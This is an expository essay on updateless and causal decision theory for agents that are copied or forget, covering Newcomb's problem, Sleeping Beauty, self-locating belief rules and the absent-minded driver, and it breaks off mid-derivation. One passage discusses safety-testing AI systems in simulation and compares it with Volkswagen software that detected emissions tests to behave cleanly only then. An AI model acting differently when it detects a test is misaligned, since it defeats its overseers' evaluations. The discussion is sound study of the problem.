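# Updateless and causal decision theory for agents that are copied or forget

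## Acts, policies and not knowing which copy you are

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the outcome. In the standard account, the agent gives each way the world might be a probability and each outcome a utility, a number for how good that outcome is. It then takes the option with the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities. Nearly everyone in the field accepts this account, but it becomes hard to apply when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. It is harder still to apply when the agent has copies, or forgets, and so cannot tell which of several identical situations it is in.

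### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and its contents depend on a predictor with an excellent record. If the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box ("one-boxing"), it put $1,000,000 inside. If it expected the agent to take both ("two-boxing"), it left the box empty. The predictor has already made its prediction and gone. Should the agent take one box or two?

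Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose effects are best, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the value of an act A as

U(A) = Σ_K P(K) · u(A, K)

where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about might depend on what it does. In Newcomb's problem only two hypotheses matter, that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. Let p be the agent's probability that it is full. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is, so a causal agent takes both boxes without needing any opinion about the predictor.

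In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz states the principle behind this argument, which is that an agent should not choose an act if it knows that some identifiable alternative would leave it better off. He is discussing a book by Arif Ahmed, who argues that whatever supports this principle for single choices also supports it for sequences of choices. Ahmed gives an example in which an agent following causal decision theory violates the sequential version, which suggests that judging acts one at a time can give different results from judging whole courses of action.

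In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood calls evidential decision theory (EDT) the most prominent rival to CDT in recent philosophy. An agent following EDT evaluates each act on the supposition that it takes that act, then chooses the best one. The probability that the box is full now depends on the act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The evidential agent takes one box, and would do so with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

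We can also take the *ex ante* view (Latin for "from beforehand") and compare ways of behaving by their prospects before the problem begins. Suppose the agent could settle on a choice before the predictor examines it. Settling on one-boxing would then affect the prediction, and hence the contents of the box, so even a causal agent would want to do so.

The ex ante view and EDT give different advice in a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The agent sees the million dollars before it chooses, so taking one box can bring no further good news about the contents, and taking both pays $1,000 more for certain. EDT therefore recommends taking both, while the ex ante view recommends taking one, because almost all one-boxers leave with a million and most two-boxers leave with $1,000. Schwarz describes the dispute in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which discusses a theory by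 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares closely related to updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent to have it. On the orthodox view, the one-boxers are irrational and do well because the predictor rewards irrationality. The two sides disagree about whether to assess an act from the agent's position when it acts or to assess the rule that produced the act. More examples of rich one-boxers will not settle this, since both sides already agree about which agents end up richer.

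### Choosing the policy instead of the act

In updateless decision theory, the agent always chooses from the ex ante view. Wei Dai first described the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 13 August 2009. The post did not yet use the name, according to the online chronology *Timeline of decision theory*.

Dai asks the reader to take the place of a decision algorithm S. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with X receives Y. If the universe is something like a program with S embedded in it, the agent should find all the places where that program calls S with X and choose the output that gives the best outcome for the whole run. An agent with five copies in identical situations therefore counts the consequences of all five acting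 alike, without first asking which of the five it is.

Dai's agent keeps its original weight on every possibility when it receives an observation X. An ordinary Bayesian agent would instead set the probability of every possibility incompatible with X to zero and scale up the rest. Dai's agent can often ignore possibilities in which it never receives X, but only because its output on X makes no difference there.

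The agent still uses evidence, because its rule assigns different outputs to different observations. In Dai's example, the agent draws balls from an urn with five red and five white. Before each draw it announces a probability of red, and it collects a score that rewards accurate probabilities. The rule with the best average score, judged in advance, is to announce the number of red balls left divided by the total number left, which is the same probability a Bayesian would announce.

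The two methods give different answers in a problem called "counterfactual mugging", which Vladimir Nesov had introduced five months earlier. If a fair coin lands heads, a reliable predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In Dai's version the agent starts with $100. With a perfect predictor, a policy of paying leaves it with an average of ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,100 = $5,050, and refusing leaves it with $100. So the updateless agent pays when the coin lands heads, although it can see that it won't receive the $10,000. Causal and evidential agents refuse at that point, as the LessWrong encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes, but would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss. Supporters of the updateless theory consider this shift a defect in the other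 two theories, while anyone who thinks that a rational agent acts on all it knows would see paying the $100 as the defect.

In a follow-up of February 2010 Dai had the agent optimise the whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once, and not each output separately. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised procedure out. Before using any input, the agent computes for every mapping f the expected utility

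EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

where E ranges over the ways things could run and M(f, E) is the agent's weight for E on the supposition that it implements f. It finds the mapping f* with the highest value, and on receiving X it returns f*(X). Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call the idea "policy selection". A *policy*, in this sense, is a rule that gives, for each observation, a probability for each action. An *updateless policy* is one with the highest expected utility as judged before any observation.

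Dai acknowledged that the full proposal depends on unsolved problems. Nobody had a general account of how an agent should form beliefs about the logical consequences of its own output, or of how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. Both problems become less serious if the description of the decision problem already lists every occasion on which the agent acts, with the probabilities and payoffs. An updateless agent then only has to calculate the expected utility of each policy and choose the policy with the highest. One can compare this modest version precisely with CDT.

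### Sleeping Beauty

A causal agent with copies needs probabilities for which copy it is, because what its act will cause may depend on that. An updateless agent can choose without them. Philosophers call beliefs about where or when one is in the world, or which copy one is, *self-locating beliefs*, to distinguish them from beliefs about what the world is like.

The standard puzzle is Sleeping Beauty, which Arnold Zuboff devised in the 1980s and Adam Elga made famous in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once, on Monday. On tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they put her back to sleep and erase her memory of it, so all the wakings feel the same to her. She knows all this. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

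"Thirders" answer 1/3, usually by an argument from frequencies that Conitzer (2015) gives in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* ("de se" beliefs are beliefs about oneself as oneself). If the experiment is run 1,000 times, about 500 wakings will follow heads and 1,000 will follow tails, so about a third of all wakings follow heads. "Halfers" answer 1/2 because Beauty's credence on Sunday was 1/2, she knew then that she would wake at least once, and she has since learned only that she is awake.

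This puzzle contains two questions that are easy to confuse. One is how Beauty should divide her credence between Monday and Tuesday, supposing the coin fell tails. The other is how she should divide it between heads and tails.

Nearly everybody agrees that Beauty should give the two tails wakings, Monday and Tuesday, equal probability, because she can't tell them apart and both certainly happen if the coin fell tails. Conitzer has a version with no coin, in which Beauty always wakes on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. He takes it to be uncontroversial that she should give each day a probability of 1/3, and thirders and halfers can both accept that.

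Halfers and thirders disagree about Beauty's credence in heads, and indifference between the tails wakings does not settle it. If that credence is h, indifference gives each tails waking (1 − h)/2. The three wakings get 1/3 each if h = 1/3, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if h = 1/2, but h = 9/10 is just as consistent with indifference. Fixing h requires another premise, and Elga's was that if Beauty learned it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, since the experimenters could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. By ordinary conditioning, her credence in heads given Monday is h divided by h + (1 − h)/2, or 2h/(1 + h), which equals 1/2 only if h = 1/3. A halfer therefore has to reject either Elga's premise or the conditioning.

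Each of the two answers follows from a general rule. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), an agent's credence in a situation is proportional to the expected number of times that situation occurs. A coin result that leads to twice as many wakings gets twice the weight. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), in the form used here, the agent first weighs whole histories by their probability, given that its present observation occurs in them at least once. It then splits each history's weight equally among the situations in it that match the observation. Extra wakings on tails therefore spread the credence for tails over more situations without increasing it.

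The fractions vary by case. Conitzer discusses a game by the philosopher James Shaw in which Beauty wakes once on heads and four times on tails, and another case in which a biased coin lands heads 99% of the time but she wakes three times either way.

| Case | Credence | SIA | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One waking on heads, two on tails | heads | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| | each tails waking | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| One waking on heads, four on tails | heads | 1/5 | 1/2 |
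| | each tails waking | 1/5 | 1/8 |
| Three wakings either way, 99% heads | heads | 99/100 | 99/100 |

In the last case the number of wakings is the same whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the rules also give the same odds of heads against tails. They disagree only when some possible histories contain more matching situations than others.

This form of SSA also yields 1/2 for heads if Beauty learns that it is Monday, because a Monday waking happens whichever way the coin fell. A halfer who instead conditioned in the ordinary way, starting from 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, would move to 2/3. Hence the name "double halving" for the rule that gives 1/2 both before and after the news. (Other versions of SSA count a wider class of observers and can give other answers.)

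The same questions arise if the drug is replaced by a machine that duplicates Beauty on tails and puts the two in identical rooms. In *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues treat both forgetting and copying as *imperfect recall*, the loss of information that the agent once had. One of their examples is an AI system that its developers test in simulation before deployment, when it will not know how it acted in the test. An *instance* is one occasion on which the agent's policy is used to choose an action, whether by a copy, by a simulation or by the same agent after forgetting.

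An updateless agent doesn't need a view about SIA or SSA. The LessWrong post *Another attempt to explain UDT* (November 2010) recommends acting as if there were no fact of the matter about whether it is Monday or Tuesday: "You're all your copies at once." Though odd as metaphysics, this describes the calculation accurately enough, because the agent evaluates a policy over whole histories, each of which already includes everything that all the instances do.

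### Names for the same ideas

Philosophers, game theorists and forum writers worked on these problems partly in isolation, and gave the same ideas several different names. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described both belief rules in 1997, calling them "consistency" and "z-consistency". In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues point out that later writers call these rules generalised thirding (GT) and generalised double halving (GDH), respectively.

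A policy passes the *causal test* if the agent, expecting to follow it at all other instances, has no causal reason to change its act at any one instance. Philosophers would call such a policy ratifiable, meaning that the agent still endorses the policy on the assumption that it has adopted it. Game theorists call it an equilibrium among the agent's several selves. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends this idea, Piccione and Rubinstein's "modified multiselves approach", to games with many players.

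| Term used here | Philosophy | Game theory | Forum writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | plan | behavioural strategy | policy, input-output mapping |
| Instance | awakening | visit to a node in an information set | copy, call to the agent's program |
| Updateless policy | ex ante best plan | ex ante optimal strategy | UDT policy, policy selection |
| SIA | thirding | consistency, generalised thirding | SIA |
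| SSA (form used here) | double halving | z-consistency, generalised double halving | SSA with minimal reference class |
| Policy that passes the causal test | ratifiable under CDT with thirding | (CDT, GT)-equilibrium, modified multiselves equilibrium | locally optimal policy, CDT+SIA |
| Evidential counterpart of that policy | EDT with double halving | (EDT, GDH)-equilibrium | EDT+SSA |

Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory* belongs with the updateless policies. He describes it as the version of updateless decision theory for problems about observers and their copies.

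### Whether updateless choice reduces to causal choice

Suppose that at every waking the experimenters offer Beauty a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. An updateless Beauty compares policies. If she always buys, she loses 60 cents on heads and gains 40 cents twice on tails, so she gains 10 cents on average and therefore buys. A causal Beauty considers only the ticket in front of her and treats her choices at any other waking as fixed. With SIA, her credence in tails is 2/3, so the ticket is worth about 67 cents to her and she also buys. With SSA, her credence is 1/2, so the ticket is worth 50 cents to her and she refuses.

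In this case, a causal agent with one particular belief rule does what the updateless agent does, without evaluating whole policies. This might happen only because the bet is simple. Or updateless choice might reduce to CDT plus a rule for self-locating belief, and the theories might seem to conflict only when the calculation leaves out the copies. A full reduction would have to hold in both directions: every updateless policy would pass the causal test, and every policy that passes would be updateless. Newcomb's problem looks like a counterexample, since causal agents take two boxes and updateless agents take one. It is a less clear one if the predictor runs a copy of the agent, because the agent then cannot be sure that it is not the copy.

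## A model of an agent that is copied or forgets

We need a common form for all problems about copies and forgetting if we are to compare updateless and causal choice across them. Jessica Taylor supplied one, which she calls a *memoryless Cartesian environment*. "Memoryless" means that the agent acts only on what it observes now. "Cartesian" alludes to Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world. The agent is likewise separate from its environment and interacts with it only by observing and acting. This is a contestable assumption, because real agents are part of the world they act in.

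### The parts of the environment

A memoryless Cartesian environment consists of:

- a set of *states*, each describing everything that matters to the problem at one moment;
- a *starting state* s₀;
- a set of *terminal states*, at which the problem ends;
- an *observation function* O, where O(s) is what the agent observes in state s;
- a set of *actions*;
- a *transition function* t, where t(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s;
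- a *utility function* u, which gives a number u(z) for each terminal state z.

A run begins at s₀. At each step the agent receives the observation for the current state and takes an action, and the transition function gives the probabilities for the next state. The run ends at a terminal state z and is worth u(z) to the agent. The agent knows all of this in advance, but while acting it may not know which state it is in.

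The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a | o) of taking action a on observation o. A policy has no other input, so if the agent observes the same thing at the first and tenth steps, it must use the same probabilities at both. The observation can include anything the agent remembers. Beauty's observation on waking includes everything she remembers from Sunday, just as the input X in Dai's original proposal contained all the agent's memories. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, also forbid the agent from using an external device to track its position. In Taylor's model, a note that the agent could read later would be part of its later observation.

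When a policy chooses actions at random, the agent randomises separately at each instance. If it instead tossed one coin beforehand and used the result at every instance, it would be picking one of several deterministic policies at random, and its average payoff could not exceed that of the best one.

Utility depends only on the terminal state, so each state must record any earlier events that affect the final utility. If Beauty can buy the 60-cent ticket at each waking, her total winnings on tails depend on what she does on both days. The Tuesday waking therefore needs two states, one in which she bought a ticket on Monday and one in which she did not, and she makes the same observation in both.

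Taylor also requires that the expected number of steps be finite, from any state and under any policy. A case from *The absent-minded variations*, a short story posted on LessWrong, shows what can go wrong without this condition. A driver circles a ring road with seven identical exits. The sixth exit pays 4 and the others pay 0. If he drives on at each exit with probability p, his expected payoff is

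4p⁵(1 − p) / (1 − p⁷)

which keeps rising towards 4/7 as p approaches 1. But at p = 1 he never leaves the road and never collects anything. Every policy is therefore worse than some other policy, and an updateless agent has no best one to choose.

### One observation at several states

The model represents copying, simulation and forgetting in the same way. In each case, the same observation arises at more than one state, and the agent follows the same policy at all of those states.

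If the coin lands tails and the experimenters erase Beauty's memory, she occupies two states a day apart. If they duplicate her instead, the copies act at the same time, but the model's steps happen in sequence. Since neither copy sees what the other does, we can let one act first, record her action in the state, and then let the other act. This gives the same observations and probabilities as the forgetting version, and therefore the same expected utility for every policy. To represent a simulation, we add a state in which someone runs the agent's program on a computer, and the transition function describes what that person does with the output.

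The instances can belong to different minds. Piccione and Rubinstein mention Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which the decision maker is an organisation of many agents with the same interests. The organisation "forgets" because its agents cannot communicate, or because it has to keep their instructions simple. The model applies to such a group as long as its members follow one policy and share one utility function.

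Some AI systems fit this description by design. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors. People would hesitate to give it their medical histories unless it deleted what it learned about those it turned down. They also discuss safety tests in simulation, which work only if the system cannot tell the test from the real world. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, software in some diesel cars detected when the car was being tested. In Taylor's terms, the test and the road gave different observations, so a single policy could make the car run clean in the test and dirty on the road. If the observations had been the same, the policy would have had to make the car run the same way in both.

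An observation can also be misleading in this model. For example, an agent in a simulation may see a box full of money when there is no money. In the forum post *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Abram Demski contrasts this with the networks of probabilistic dependence he had previously used to represent decision problems. In those networks, the agent treats whatever it observes as true, so it cannot consider that it might be in a simulation. In Taylor's environment, the agent is certain only that it made the observation, and its doubt about whether the observation is accurate becomes doubt about which state it is in.

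### Values, frequencies and credences

For a terminal state z, let V_π(z) = u(z). For any other state s, the expected utility of being there and following policy π from then on is

V_π(s) = Σ_a π(a | O(s)) · Q_π(s, a)

where Q_π(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards:

Q_π(s, a) = Σ_s′ t(s′ | s, a) · V_π(s′)

Each formula uses the other, but each step moves on to the next state, so we can work backwards from the terminal states. If the run can loop, the formulas become simultaneous equations, which have a single solution because the expected number of steps is finite.

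Q_π(s, a) is the expected utility if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards, even if it makes the same observation again later in the run. A causal agent reasons about its other instances this way, because its act here does not cause theirs. The updateless agent needs only the value of the starting state, V_π(s₀), which is the expected utility of the policy before anything has happened. We write this as U(π), and an updateless policy maximizes it.

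A causal agent also needs a credence for each state it might be in, and the model derives these credences from frequencies. The *visit frequency* of a state is the expected number of times that the run passes through it:

F_π(s) = Σ_n Pr(the run is in s at step n | π)

A frequency can be greater than 1 if the run can return to the same state. Added up over all the non-terminal states, the frequencies give the expected number of steps, so they are all finite. The frequency of an observation, F_π(o), is the sum of the frequencies of the states that produce it. If O(s) = o, the credence in s under the self-indication assumption (SIA) is

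SIA_π(s | o) = F_π(s) / F_π(o)

For Beauty, the Monday wakings after heads and after tails each have frequency 1/2. If she buys a ticket with probability q at each waking, the two Tuesday states have frequencies q/2 and (1 − q)/2, which sum to 1/2. The total is 3/2, so the formula gives each waking probability 1/3, which is the thirders' answer.

Piccione and Rubinstein justify the formula by long-run frequencies, as thirders do in Beauty's case. They point out that it resembles Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence. They add that the two are equivalent if the observation can occur at most once in a run, in which case F_π(o) is the probability of making the observation. If the observation can recur, F_π(o) may exceed 1, in which case it is not a probability.

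The formula is undefined if the policy never leads to the observation o, because F_π(o) is then 0. Taylor avoids dividing by zero by leaving out the denominator. A causal agent compares actions on observation o by weighting each Q_π(s, a) by its credence in s and adding up the results. The denominator is the same for every action, so leaving it out does not change which action has the highest total.

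### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example has a single observation and two non-terminal states. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway with two intersections. Turning off at the first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and turning off at the second takes him home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel at the end of the highway, worth 1. The intersections look the same, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another.

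In a comment on *The absent-minded variations*, Taylor writes the problem out as a memoryless Cartesian environment. It has five states: the two intersections, which she labels X and Y, and the three places where the trip can end. X is the starting state. The two actions are exiting and continuing, and there is one observation, which we can call "intersection". A policy is therefore a single number, the probability p of continuing. (Taylor uses p for the probability of exiting, so her formulas look different.)

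| State | Observation | Exit leads to | Continue leads to | Visit frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, first intersection | "intersection" | disastrous area (0) | Y | 1 |
| Y, second intersection | "intersection" | home (4) | motel (1) | p |

He always reaches X, and he reaches Y only if he continues at X, so the frequencies are 1 for X and p for Y. His SIA credences are therefore 1/(1 + p) for X and p/(1 + p) for Y. If p = 1/2, then in 1,000 trips he would reach X every time and Y about 500 times, so his credence in being at X should be 2/3.

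At Y the values of the actions do not depend on the policy: Q(Y, exit) = 4 and Q(Y, continue) = 1. The expected utility of being at Y is therefore

V(Y) = 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p

At X, exiting is worth 0 and continuing takes him to Y, so Q(X, exit) = 0 and Q(X, continue) = 4 − 3p. The value of the whole trip is

U(p) = V(X) = p(4 − 3p) = 4p − 3p²

Adding up the payoffs of the possible endings, weighted by their probabilities, gives the same answer. He gets home, which is worth 4, with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel, which is worth 1, with probability p², so his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

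Beauty could work out her credences from the set-up of the experiment, but the driver's credences depend on his own policy. If he is sure to continue, he is equally likely to be at either intersection. If he is sure to exit, he must be at the first. He therefore has to know or assume what he generally does at intersections before he can judge where he is. Much of the dispute over the example concerns what he should conclude if he reconsiders his plan on the road.

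Dai wrote the same problem as a short program in *The Absent-Minded Driver*. The program calls the agent's decision procedure with a random string as input. If the output is "exit", the payoff is 0. Otherwise the program calls the same procedure again with a new random string, and the payoff is 4 if this output is "exit" and 1 if it is not. The agent can use the random strings to randomise independently at each intersection. The program does not specify whether one forgetful driver makes both decisions or two copies make one each, and the calculation is the same in both cases.

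In one version of the story in *The absent-minded variations*, the driver gets some evidence about where he is. A sign at the first intersection reads "first" but is lit only half the time, and the second intersection has no lit sign. O allows only one observation per state, so we split X into a lit state and a dark state, and add a new starting state, the bar, from which the driver reaches each with frequency 1/2. If he always continues when the sign is lit, and continues with probability 1/2 when he sees no light, he reaches Y with frequency 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. When he sees no light, his credence that he is at the first intersection is (1/2)/(1/2 + 3/4) = 2/5, down from 2/3 without the sign. The same method works for any noisy observation.

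### Two older models

Taylor's environment is closely related to what computer scientists call a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Both have states, observations, actions and transition probabilities, but the agent in a POMDP normally uses its whole history of observations and actions. It can summarise this history as a belief, which assigns a probability to each state, and act on that belief. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) defines a *memoryless* policy as one that depends only on the current observation. Demski suggests that computer scientists would recognise Taylor's model as a "memoryless POMDP".

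People who work on POMDPs usually restrict the agent's memory to make a problem manageable. According to *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), finding the best policy is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do it for every POMDP. It becomes decidable if the agent has only a finite memory, but the resulting policy may be worse than one that uses the full history. For an agent that someone has copied or drugged, the lack of memory is part of the problem it faces, so it cannot use a policy that needs more memory.

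Game theorists use a *one-player game with imperfect recall*, drawn as a tree that branches at each action and chance event and has a payoff at the end of every branch. Nodes that the player cannot tell apart form an *information set*, and the player must use the same action probabilities at all of them. An information set plays the same role as an observation. Only one path leads to each node of a tree, whereas a run in Taylor's environment can reach a state by several routes, or more than once. If runs have a maximum length, we can turn the environment into a tree by making a separate node for each possible history. The frequency of a node is then the probability of reaching it, although the frequency of an information set can still exceed 1.

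Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953, and most game theorists afterwards left imperfect recall aside. A player has perfect recall if any two nodes in the same information set follow the same history of information sets and actions. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert et al., 2020) distinguishes several ways of losing it. A player might remember everything up to some point and then forget only which action she took there. She might forget something she had observed. Or she might be *absent-minded*, which means that two nodes on the same path belong to one information set. The driver is absent-minded, and so is Beauty after tails, because neither can tell whether they have already faced the same situation. Absent-mindedness makes the frequency of an observation differ from the probability that it occurs at all.

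### Utility as a polynomial

The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Some of these are constants that come from chance, and the others are action probabilities, which the policy sets. A policy's expected utility is the sum of each complete history's probability times its payoff, so it is a polynomial in the action probabilities. If an observation occurs k times in a history, its action probabilities contribute k factors to that history's term. For example, the driver's expected utility contains p² because he can continue twice. Tewolde and colleagues give an example with three intersections, where the driver gets 10 for exiting at the third, 1 for driving past all three and 0 for exiting earlier. If he continues with probability c and exits with probability e = 1 − c, his expected utility is c³ + 10c²e.

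The degree of the polynomial is at most the largest number of decisions the agent can make in one run, so runs must have a maximum length. A finite expected length is not enough. Suppose the car on the ring road breaks down with probability 1/10 at the end of each lap, which ends the trip with a payoff of 0. The expected number of steps is then finite for every p, but the expected utility is 4p⁵(1 − p)/(1 − 0.9p⁷), a ratio of two polynomials.

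Unless the agent is absent-minded, meaning that some observation can occur twice in one run, some deterministic policy is at least as good as any random one. Piccione and Rubinstein credit this result to Isbell, and we can also derive it from the polynomial. If no observation can occur twice, each term contains at most one action probability for each observation. Expected utility is then linear in the agent's behaviour on any one observation while its behaviour on the others stays fixed. A linear function of probabilities is highest when some single action has probability 1, so we can make the policy deterministic at one observation after another without lowering its value.

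Powers higher than 1 remove this guarantee. The driver gets 1 if he always continues and 0 if he always exits, but he averages 1.25 if he tosses a fair coin at each intersection. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) gives a problem with one observation and K actions in which every best memoryless policy gives some probability to all K. In a maze in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021), four positions look alike to the agent. An agent that saw its true position would go left from two of them and right from the other two. The memoryless agent goes each way about half the time, because with a fixed direction it would never reach the goal from some starting points. An earlier paper by Tewolde and colleagues (2023) gives a more practical case, a recommendation system with copies on many people's phones that cannot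 communicate with each other for a day. The designers want to learn which content works best. They would learn very little from a deterministic policy, which would show every user the same thing, so each copy should choose at random.

Every polynomial in action probabilities is also the expected utility of some problem with imperfect recall. Take 2x²y − 3xyz, an example from the 2026 paper by Tewolde and colleagues. Suppose there are three possible observations, and the agent answers "yes" to them with probabilities x, y and z. If a fair coin lands heads, the agent makes the x observation twice and the y observation once, and receives 4 if it says "yes" all three times. If the coin lands tails, the agent makes each observation once, and loses 6 if it says "yes" all three times. All other outcomes have utility 0. The expected utility is therefore ½ × 4x²y − ½ × 6xyz = 2x²y − 3xyz.

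Choosing an updateless policy is therefore as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary polynomial over such a range. That problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. A fast method does exist for agents with perfect recall. Tewolde and colleagues tried a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer when it finishes, but it finished only on tiny problems. An updateless agent can therefore be unable in practice to find the best policy, even when it has a complete description of its situation and a clear standard for which policy is best.

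## The absent-minded driver before and during the trip

While he is still in the bar, the driver only has to find the probability p of continuing that maximises his expected payoff, U(p) = 4p − 3p². The slope is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. If he continues with this probability at each intersection, he ends up in the disastrous area with probability 1/3, at home with probability 2/9 and at the motel with probability 4/9. His expected payoff is therefore 2/9 × 4 + 4/9 × 1 = 4/3. Every other p does worse, since U(p) = 4/3 − 3(p − 2/3)².

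A driver with a good memory would not need to randomise. If he continued with probability p₁ at the first intersection and p₂ at the second, his expected payoff would be p₁(4 − 3p₂). This reaches its maximum of 4 when he always continues at the first and always exits at the second. The forgetful driver cannot tell the intersections apart, so he has to use the same probability at both. To get home he must continue at the first and exit at the second, which he can only do by chance. He also has to randomise separately at each intersection, because a single coin toss in the bar would make him do the same thing at both.

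Piccione and Rubinstein show that in any problem where the agent can face the same observation twice in one run, payoffs can be chosen so that randomizing beats every deterministic policy. Suppose one complete history in which the agent responds differently the two times pays 1, and every other history pays 0. A deterministic policy always earns 0 because it responds the same way both times, while a policy that gives every action some probability sometimes earns 1.

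### Reconsidering at an intersection

The puzzle starts when the driver reaches an intersection and reconsiders his plan. In Piccione and Rubinstein's simplest version, he cannot toss a coin to decide, so his best plan is to continue at every intersection, which is worth 1. At an intersection, he reasons that this plan takes him through both, so he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting now is then worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is better than 1. But if he exits at intersections, he would have left the highway at the first one, so he must be there now, and exiting is worth 0. Continuing then seems better, but the same reasoning leads him back to exiting.

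Letting him randomise does not remove the problem. Let α be his credence that he is at the first intersection, and suppose he is choosing a new p for this intersection and any later one. If he is at the first, the new plan is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, it is worth 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

The slope is α(4 − 6p) − 3(1 − α), or 7α − 3 − 6αp, so the best p is

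p = (7α − 3) / (6α)

or 0 if this is negative. With the plan p = 2/3, his SIA credence in being at the first intersection is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Putting α = 3/5 into the formula gives p = 1/3. By his own lights he gains from the switch, because the expected payoff goes up from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who made this switch at every intersection would average U(1/3) = 1 over the whole trip, which is less than the 4/3 he started with.

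People often abandon a good plan because their tastes change or they learn how a chance event turned out. Neither has happened to the driver. He was certain in the bar that he would reach an intersection, and now he has reached one. Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict here between two principles that both seem sensible. One is that an agent who has found the best plan need not check it again until its information or preferences change. The other is that an agent should always maximise its expected payoff given its current beliefs.

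The formula returns the original p of 2/3 only if α = 1, meaning the driver is sure that he has not yet passed an intersection. Switching to SSA does not restore the original p either, since it gives α = 2/3 and a revised p of 5/12.

After changing his plan to 1/3, the driver could reconsider again. His credence would now be 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4, and the formula would tell him to continue with probability 1/2. In general, if his current plan is to continue with probability q, then α = 1/(1 + q) and the formula simplifies to

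p = 2/3 − q/2

Starting from 2/3, the successive answers are 1/3, 1/2, 5/12, 11/24 and so on. They converge to 4/9, the value for which p = q. A driver who plans to continue with probability 4/9 does not want to revise his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein call such a plan *time consistent*, and this is the driver's only such plan. It is worth U(4/9) = 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the plan he made in the bar is worth.

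The same thing can happen when the best plan involves no randomising. In another of their examples, the agent goes left or right at two forks that look the same, and then at a third fork that it recognises. Going left all three times pays 1. Going left, right and right pays 3, and every other route pays nothing. The best plan is always to go left. But at either of the first two forks, the agent thinks it is equally likely to be at the first or the second, and it would rather go right from then on. That pays 3 if it is at the second fork and 0 if it is at the first, for an average of 1.5.

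### Controlling one intersection at a time

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in the same 1997 issue of *Games and Economic Behavior* with *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a title Dai later reused for his post. They accept that the driver has different things to consider when planning and on the road, but deny any inconsistency. According to Piccione and Rubinstein's summary in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their main point is that a driver at one intersection can determine what he does there but not what he does at the other, "where he isn't". Aumann, Hart and Perry add that whatever reasoning is right at one intersection is right at the other, and that the driver knows this. He can coordinate the two choices only before he sets out.

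To see what difference this makes, let q be the probability with which the driver expects to continue at the other intersection, and let p be the probability he chooses here. His SIA credences are again 1/(1 + q) for the first and q/(1 + q) for the second. If he is at the first, he gets p(4 − 3q), because q now governs what happens later. If he is at the second, he gets 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is

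[p(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3p)] / (1 + q) = [4q + (4 − 6q)p] / (1 + q)

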